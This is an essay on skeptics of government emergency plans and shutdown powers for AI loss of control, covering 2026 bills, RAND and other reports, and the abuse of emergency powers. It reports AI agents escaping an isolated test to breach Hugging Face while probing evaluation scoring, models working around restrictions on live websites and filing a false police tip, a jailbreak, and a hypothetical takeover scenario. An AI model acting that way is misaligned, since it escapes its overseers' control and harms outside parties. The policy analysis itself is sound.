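# Skeptics of government emergency planning for AI loss of control

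## The plans and shutdown powers in dispute

Governments write emergency plans for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks. More recently, preparedness advocates have proposed plans for what researchers call AI loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own, against the wishes of the people running it, and they cannot stop it. The advocates want governments to decide now who would watch for such an event, whom a company would have to tell, and who would be responsible for each part of the response. Some also want officials to be able to order a company to switch a model off, a power often called a "kill switch".

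In the United States, the argument entered proposed legislation in 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the two events that prompted this. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two models from the AI company Anthropic, and in July an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) from its rival OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. Skeptics of the proposals make two different complaints, that loss of control is too speculative to plan for and that officials would abuse the powers.

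### What counts as loss of control

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) defined loss of control in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for RAND, a nonprofit research institute. The term covers situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition excludes a runaway trading algorithm, because it is not general-purpose, and a chatbot that gives bad medical advice while its developer can still correct it.

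Loss of control differs from misuse in that nobody asked for the harmful act. When a model helps a person with a weapon at that person's request, it has done what its user wanted, and the remedy is to stop the user. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which explains the July version of a House bill on frontier models (the most capable models of their time), lists the two separately in its definition of catastrophic risk. One entry covers a model that helps someone build a weapon, and another covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A third covers cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

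Ordinary system failure also differs from loss of control. When a data center loses power or an update makes a model worse, engineers can still switch the service off and repair it. These categories can overlap. For example, a thief could steal a model and run it, and it could then do things the thief never intended. But the distinction matters for emergency planning because police already have procedures for criminals, and companies have them for outages.

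### Plans and powers

An emergency plan sets out in advance how people will detect an incident, share information and coordinate a response. It need not give anyone new legal power. SB 53, a 2025 California law, contains part of such a plan. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, frontier developers must report critical incidents within 15 days through a system that the state's emergency office runs. If the threat is imminent, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The law does not give the emergency office authority to switch anything off.

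An emergency power is legal authority for officials to act faster or go further than ordinary law allows. With a shutdown order, for example, a cabinet secretary tells a company to turn off its model, and the company has to obey before it can challenge the order.

RAND's recommendations almost all concern planning. Somani and colleagues found that governments and developers lacked a common framework for analyzing loss of control, agreement on the best warning signs, and a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They wanted governments to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, improve information sharing (including the tracking of computing resources), and consider requiring companies to report risks and incidents. They also called for disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers inside AI companies, and for better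 coordination across sectors and borders. They recommended that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, build better tests for dangerous capabilities, and prepare quick, flexible containment measures.

That list does not include a government shutdown order. The report also acknowledges that little is known about containment. Somani and colleagues warned that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. Models may also behave differently in testing than in use, which weakens the main method of early detection.

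China's national emergency plan has listed AI among the risks it covers since 2025.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, as cosponsor. A critic could accept one of the bill's two parts and reject the other.

The first half resembles planning. Companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off its users or particular accounts, and shut it down altogether. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. When writing them, CISA would have to consider graduated measures, from slowing a model or disabling one capability to full shutdown,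 and the risk that such measures could themselves disrupt critical infrastructure.

The second half would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to take any of those steps, as long as the action is proportionate to the incident. The Secretary would act through CISA's director, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its usage data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance, by inspection if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

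Few companies fall within the bill's definitions. A model is covered only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Its operator must offer it to others and must have earned, with its affiliates, at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. But CISA would revise the definitions of covered companies and models by rule every year, so these thresholds could change.

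The Secretary may act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
- unintended conduct by the model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

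Only the second of these requires any harm. The bill therefore defines loss of control much more broadly than RAND does. The bill's examples include a model that alters safety restrictions without authorization, so on a literal reading a coding agent that changes a permission setting to finish a job sooner could meet the test. The proportionality requirement should keep the Secretary from ordering a shutdown in that case, but not from issuing some other order. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), described the authority as covering AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is narrower than the bill's text.

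The text does not count events during red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or "other structured testing" as covered incidents. This exclusion is clearly meant to avoid discouraging tests, since developers provoke bad behavior in order to find it and the law would otherwise punish them for succeeding. But it is unclear how much the exclusion covers. The agent that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal OpenAI evaluation, and a lawyer could argue either that this was structured testing or that the testing ended when the agent got out.

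A company that violated the bill's general requirements would risk a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum for defying an emergency order would be $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion over a year. The Secretary would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty.

Review comes only after an order takes effect. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days, and the bill doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary's answer first. Federal appeals courts can ordinarily suspend an agency's order while they hear a case, though the bill doesn't address this. The bill also sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's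 finding and no expiration date for orders.

Other drafters avoided these omissions. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order from the Secretary of Commerce would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, with renewal only on a new finding, and the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. An order would require an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The News International reported in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) that Anthropic has circulated a draft with nearly the same figures, under which a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model. Both proposals set a higher threshold for harm than Lieu's bill, but they would allow action before the harm happens, while under Lieu's bill the Secretary would have to wait for an incident of some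 kind.

The bill has not become law. PolicyRisk's tracking page for the bill, *HR9917*, lists eleven cosponsors as of October 5, two of them Republicans, and no roll call votes. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### California's recommendations

California's proposal is broader but less developed. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency responded in November with a report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond". The agency consulted the state's emergency office and was advised by four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

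*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes the recommendations. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their own models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the legislature let such an order take effect before a court reviewed it, as Lieu's bill would, a company that thought the order was a mistake would have to keep its model offline while contesting it.

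The report also recommends giving the state authority to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The Kill Switch Act has no equivalent provision. The state would not limit automated AI research now, but it would have the authority to do so later. This emergency power differs from a shutdown order because it restricts how a company does research, possibly well before any model has misbehaved. Someone could therefore accept that the state should be able to stop a system already causing harm and still oppose this power.

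Alongside these powers, the agency proposed more ordinary regulation: baseline safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and wider incident reporting. As of December 2026, all of these proposals remain recommendations that the legislature would have to turn into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

### The SAFE AI Act

The third proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline on November 19. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, impose civil penalties, and let states adopt stricter rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs described its emergency authority as "targeted"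 and meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

The sponsors followed with a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged it the strongest of three federal bills that would let the Commerce Department block dangerous models; the others are a revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI, a federal testing center, require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, similar to California's standby cap.

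The draft would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, Hashim and colleagues note, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months. Until then, the government would hold the power without most of the testing and oversight meant to inform its use. As of early December, the text is still a draft for comment.

### Where the skeptics stand

Some skeptics think loss of control, in RAND's sense, is too remote or too vague to be worth officials' time, and that governments should focus on misuse, fraud or ordinary software faults instead. They object to emergency plans as well as shutdown powers, because if nobody can describe the event, neither criteria for detecting it nor a trigger for a shutdown would be useful.

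Other skeptics object to letting a cabinet secretary or governor shut down a company's main product based on an official finding. They may still take the risk seriously, and a few may think it severe. They could accept nearly everything on RAND's list, along with SB 53's reporting rules and the first half of the Kill Switch Act, and still oppose the act's second half.

A skeptic can also hold both views, and each makes the other stronger. If real loss of control is very rare, then most of the times officials invoke the power will be false alarms or pretexts, even if the officials are no worse than average. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely has to weigh those abuses against the disasters an order might prevent.

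## The case that loss of control is too speculative to plan for

Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, have argued since 2024 that governments should not base policy on forecasts of an AI catastrophe. They object to using a danger that nobody can measure to justify restricting what people may build, but they have endorsed several measures that would fit easily into an emergency plan.

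### Probabilities without a track record

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, considered how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubts it. One way is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events, and they thought the substitutes people have tried, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are not evidence about whether anyone will lose control of an AI system. Another way is to calculate the probability from a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics.

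That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.12% or less.

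A forecaster's record on other questions won't settle whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects only one question in a hundred, and giving 1% to something that doesn't happen costs very few points. If the two answer different sets of questions, they would need about a hundred million forecasts before the better one reliably came out ahead under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. (Giving both of them the same questions would cut the logarithmic figure to roughly a hundred thousand, which is still hopeless.)

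A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities at least make forecasters accountable, since others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. Such tracking works for benchmark scores and economic effects, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to forecast, but not for an event that can happen only once.

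A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a better objection, which is that unreliable estimates can't show that the risk is low either. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply would be that the burden of proof is on the state. They think a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a guess doesn't provide one. Because this argument is mainly about restrictions, it has much less force against an emergency plan, which restricts hardly anyone. It also concerns extinction, whereas loss of control as RAND defines it includes much smaller disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", and some emergency plans would pass that test.

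### Whether anyone can describe the event

Loss of control is harder for emergency planners to describe than a flood. In a report for the safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that published definitions differ on whether the AI must be more intelligent than humans and whether people could regain control afterwards. They favor preparation, but warned that without a usable definition officials may raise false alarms over minor events, which would strengthen the view that the whole threat is speculative.

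*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, calls a risk speculative if its true value may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no amount of observation now will reveal whether a war will happen.

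They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intentions with disastrous results, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. Their main reason is that organizations test a system in minor roles before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to quickly fetch paperclips ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They regard deception, in which a system behaves well in tests and badly later, as an engineering problem that developers can work on by examining the model's internals and using other AI systems to detect it.

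Under this definition, calling a risk speculative is not an argument against monitoring it. For example, when an asteroid had a 2% chance of impact, the sensible response was to keep measuring.

Preparedness advocates have also tried to supply the missing description of how control could be lost. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagined a company whose newest model speeds up its AI research tenfold. Tests suggest the model will soon be able to deceive its overseers. The safety staff ask for a pause, but executives refuse because they fear a less careful competitor. Within days or months the researchers no longer understand the experiments, and the model, which has won the executives' trust and been given more computing power, attempts a takeover. Wasil and colleagues conceded that this story "on its own seems quite unlikely".

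Advocates of planning have argued that a threat only has to be plausible to justify planning, and that officials who work on terrorism and pandemics also prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. I think this analogy is only partly right. Those officials know that attacks and outbreaks happen because they have a long history of them to study, while skeptics doubt that an AI takeover can happen at all.

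But many of the recommendations don't depend on how the scenario ends. Wasil and colleagues pointed out that employees would probably notice trouble first and might not know whom to call. An official who took the call might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why faster AI research was dangerous. Trained hotline staff, named contacts and regular drills would help with all of these problems, and also if a foreign government stole a model.

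The last stage of Wasil and colleagues' scenario is much harder for a skeptic to accept. The government would halt the system's development within 48 hours, and they thought the United States would then probably nationalize AI development. A skeptic who agreed to the hotline could fairly complain that the plan also gave the government enormous power.

### Known harms and general resilience

Officials who prepare for an AI takeover have less time for other problems. *AI as Normal Technology* lists job losses, discrimination, mass surveillance and the concentration of power among the harms that deserve more attention than catastrophe if AI develops as its authors expect. They think governments already spend too little on preventing pandemics, and they worry that treating an old problem like bioterrorism as an AI risk would shift effort from controlling dangerous materials to controlling models.

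This matters more for larger plans. A tabletop exercise takes some officials a day or two. A government that accepted an estimate of a 1% chance of billions of deaths would have reason to multiply its spending and perhaps to stop AI development, which is the response Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

These skeptics would rather build resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan used computer security as their example. Internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and defenders responded with better browsers, faster patching and payments to people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any human have been freely available for years, and they came to be used mainly for defense. The U.S. government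 did try to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, but it eventually gave up, and encryption went on to make online banking possible.

They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. These criteria fit a ban on releasing models that criminals might misuse better than they fit a shutdown order after a loss-of-control incident, because in the latter case there is no criminal and the company running the model is most responsible. Lieu's bill also requires an incident before the Secretary can act, though the incident need not be harmful. The remaining objection is that one official would be acting alone.

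Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, puts more weight on existing law. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that governments should allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear, because policies designed around the worst case also prevent the best outcomes. His R Street paper *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applied this argument to AI and pointed to tools governments already have, such as product recalls, consumer-protection law and lawsuits over defective products. This approach works best when harms are small enough to learn from and courts can set damages for them.

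Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the resilience argument has a practical weakness. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the federal government has been poor at providing each of these. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect this is why a single order from the executive looks so attractive.

It also overlaps heavily with what preparedness advocates want. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends some measures regardless of how AI develops, including early warning systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers, all of which resemble items on RAND's list. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, argued for preparedness in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) and proposed similar measures. It wanted the government to monitor AI capabilities, write contingency plans, rehearse them with companies and review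 incidents afterwards, all without "onerous regulations". It argued that preparation would also protect the industry, since the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back by decades.

But CNAS also asked officials to plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed. A skeptic who suspects that light measures lead to heavier ones can cite that recommendation.

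Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known skeptics, have kept their position in 2026, but they have now named a development that would undermine their framework and are setting up a way to watch for it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from early July, Narayanan (2026) defended the normal-technology view "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In October, the Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) presented him as still making the same case. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization whose work will include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement to get early warning of its effects. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written, and the three plan to repeat the tests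 regularly with better models.

### A cheap plan and a costly power

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much of the skeptics' argument holds when emergency plans and emergency powers are considered separately. Suppose a serious loss-of-control event would cause $200 billion in damage. An emergency plan costs $20 million a year and would prevent 10% of the damage, or $20 billion. A shutdown power would prevent a further 40%, or $80 billion, but officials would use it wrongly once every five years, costing $10 billion each time, or an average of $2 billion a year.

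Either measure is worth having if the yearly probability of the event times the damage avoided exceeds the yearly cost. The plan breaks even at a yearly probability of 0.1% ($20 million divided by $20 billion), and the power at 2.5% ($2 billion divided by $80 billion).

| Yearly probability of the event | Net yearly value of the plan | Net yearly value of the power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | −$10 million | −$1.96 billion |
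| 0.5% | +$80 million | −$1.6 billion |
| 5% | +$980 million | +$2 billion |

The probabilities in the table differ by a factor of 100, about the spread that Narayanan and Kapoor complained of. Someone who doesn't know which row is right can still support the plan, because being wrong about it costs at most $20 million a year. But they have no good basis for deciding on the power, which could lose nearly $2 billion a year or gain as much. Unreliable probabilities are thus a much better argument against powers than against plans. They don't refute the case for a power, though, because refusing it would be an expensive mistake if the bottom row is right.

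The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the plan also saved $20 million a year by helping with ordinary cyberattacks, it would be worth having even if loss of control were impossible. But if having a plan made the power one percentage point more likely to exist in a given year, the plan's expected cost would rise by $20 million and its break-even point would double. If the damage were $20 trillion, the power would break even at 0.025%. With high enough damage, any probability would justify any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager.

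Experience might not improve the estimates much either. Slate (2023) observed in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox* that when a government acts on a forecast and prevents the disaster, nobody sees the emergency that would have justified the action. It could therefore be hard to tell a successful shutdown from a needless one.

People who disagree about AI's future can still agree on the need to plan. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a conversation between Ege Erdil, who gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needs a sensible plan in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably not accept either estimate.

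Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also argued that governments could prepare automatic circuit breakers now with little political difficulty, modeled on stock market trading halts. Measures against an AI that was actively resisting would be harder, because they would need national-security authorization and, in the worst case, would include shutting down power supplies. Some of the circuit breakers would also be harder to use than to prepare, since they include emergency shutdowns by regulators and splitting up national networks.

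### The incidents of 2026

By July 20, 2026, Hugging Face had disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its production infrastructure (Underhill, 2026, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*). On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. CNAS called this the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and hacking into another system.

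An August investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board despite measures meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

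In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by U.S. government agencies. In most cases, the models had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The case took two months to come to light, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

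These incidents make it hard to argue that all planning is premature. Systems at two leading companies acted on outside computers in ways their developers didn't intend. This raised ordinary planning questions, such as who should have noticed and how quickly a company must tell the people affected. For example, arranging the phone call that the Philadelphia police needed in July would not have required a theory of superintelligence.

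The incidents also weaken one part of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicted that unreliable systems would fail in less critical settings before anyone trusted them with serious decisions. OpenAI's agents did fail in a test, but the test reached an outside company, so early failures offer protection only if the tests are properly contained.

Other parts of the argument held up better. The police site marked the false tip as spam, so an ordinary filter downstream of the model worked. The known harm was also limited. Stix and colleagues use "deviation" for events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes such as extinction. Based on what is publicly known, both incidents were deviations.

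Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, went further, arguing that OpenAI simply hadn't restricted its agents properly and that commentators had panicked because they accepted the industry's story about its products' power. He is right that a break-in by badly confined agents isn't evidence of a plan to seize power, but bad confinement is one of the things an emergency plan is for. RAND's definition depends on whether human oversight adequately constrains a system, and in this case it didn't.

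No one knows whether such incidents could grow into a catastrophe. Astronomers can use small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur because they know how frequency relates to size. AI researchers now have a few small incidents but know of no similar relationship. Agents that harm a stranger to find out how the evaluation was scored are pursuing a narrow goal, and they may or may not resemble a future system that tries to keep its developer from switching it off. Mandatory incident reports would at least begin to supply the missing data, so skeptics have a reason to want them.

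### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

This gives Thierer's side a real example. A state went to court within four months, without any emergency power, and the threat of damages gives every developer a reason to contain its tests better. Proving who caused the harm is often difficult in liability cases, but here OpenAI had already identified the agents as its own.

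The lawsuit is weaker evidence that ordinary law could handle a serious emergency. No court has ruled on the claim, and a suit filed in November can't stop an attack in July. Courts can sometimes issue urgent injunctions, but only if someone knows about the problem and asks for one. Damages also deter little once the harm exceeds what a company could pay.

The state's theory also challenges the view that such events are too speculative to plan for. To win on it, California has to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, and if a company should have foreseen it, a government can reasonably plan for the next one.

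## The case that emergency powers over AI would be abused

Skeptics who object to shutdown orders cite presidents' past use of emergency powers and, since June 2026, the U.S. government's treatment of two of Anthropic's models.

### The record of American emergency powers

Criticism of American emergency law comes from both right and left. *The Constitution and Emergencies*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls the problem "government by emergency". Two law professors write in a handbook chapter for the libertarian Cato Institute that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). Both works concern emergency law in general, not AI.

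Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, gives the most detailed account. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 gives a president broad discretion to declare a national emergency. A declaration unlocks powers in 137 statutory provisions, according to Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025). Some of these would let a president take over or shut down communications facilities, or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval.

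In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had repeatedly refused him the money. Unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low, and Trump said that he "didn't need to do this" but wanted to build the wall faster. The Brennan Center recorded that year that Congress voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency stayed in force. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of just over a third of either one.

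Democrats have done this too. In 2022, after Congress had failed to act on student debt, President Biden tried to forgive it under an emergency power. The Supreme Court stopped him because the law he relied on allowed only smaller changes to repayment terms.

That case shows that courts can enforce limits, but they usually defer to the president in an emergency. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, traced this deference from Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports through the internment of Japanese Americans to Trump's first-term travel bans, with a few famous exceptions. He also noted that more than 40 declared emergencies were still in effect in October 2025.

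Goitein's history contains some evidence against this case. Apart from imposing economic sanctions, which they had long treated as routine foreign policy, presidents declared only five emergencies under the 1976 law before 2019. All five responded to sudden events such as the September 11 attacks. For over four decades, presidents mostly left a very loose law alone. A skeptic would answer that presidents restrained themselves without the law requiring it, so the restraint ended when a president chose otherwise.

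A power to shut down AI models would be much narrower than the 1976 law, since it would apply to a few companies and require a specific finding. The law's record is still relevant to Lieu's bill because the bill has no standard of proof or expiration date.

### Fear of AI as grounds for emergency powers

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who writes for Cato, has applied this argument to AI. In October, he warned in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) that growing fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Four days later, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), he objected that lawmakers hadn't made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off, or when using it would be justified. The 2026 proposals differ on who would use the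 switch.

Frazier supports planning for AI emergencies. In *Preparing for an inevitable AI emergency*, he wrote that AI accidents "will come" and proposed an emergency fund to pay for the response. Under his proposal, Congress could require AI companies to contribute according to their revenue or the scale of their operations, and an independent body would handle claims. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) examines Cold War-era provisions in 35 state constitutions that give legislatures special powers to keep government running after a disaster. Courts have rarely interpreted these provisions, and Frazier wanted scholars to settle what they mean and states to clarify them before an emergency. This fits with his later warnings, because he wanted the limits on emergency powers to be clear before anyone was frightened enough to use them.

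Rozenshtein argues that AI will itself expand presidential power. Past emergencies were rare and eventually ended, which limited how long presidents could use emergency powers. But AI makes attacks cheaper for foreign adversaries, so the threat may never go away. He imagines an AI attack on the power grid or the banks, after which the president invokes several emergency laws within hours and AI systems begin monitoring network traffic and screening financial transactions. The crisis might be over in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. Later, the president's own AI systems might assess threats and decide what counts as an emergency.

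This scenario concerns a foreign attack, not loss of control. It also involves surveillance, which expands what the government can do, while a shutdown order only stops a company from using its own model. However, an official who can choose which company's model to switch off has leverage over every company that sells one, even if the official never issues an order.

The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* also argues that lawsuits, competitors and reputational damage punish private firms for errors, if imperfectly, while a government acting to prevent a catastrophe gets much weaker feedback. This is a good reason to require reviews after any shutdown, but a weaker reason to rely on firms alone, since OpenAI already faced all of those pressures when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

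A commentary in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, argued that Lieu's bill gives CISA too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk, and that building in a remote kill switch would weaken systems that need to be very secure. As of early December 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the R Street Institute and Reason magazine do not appear to have taken positions on the bill.

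### The order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

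The letter required a license before any foreign national could have access to either model. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order covered foreign users in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was therefore disabling both models for everyone. The company said hundreds of millions of people had access to the public model.

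The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a rule. The department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described extending the controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

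### The disputed facts

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. But he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. Both reporters had seen copies of the letter. It apparently identified the users who worried the government but didn't explain why these two models in particular would be dangerous in their hands.

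The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

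Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including some from other companies, could reproduce the exploit. The company was testing its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position within two days of the order. Reuters quoted a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

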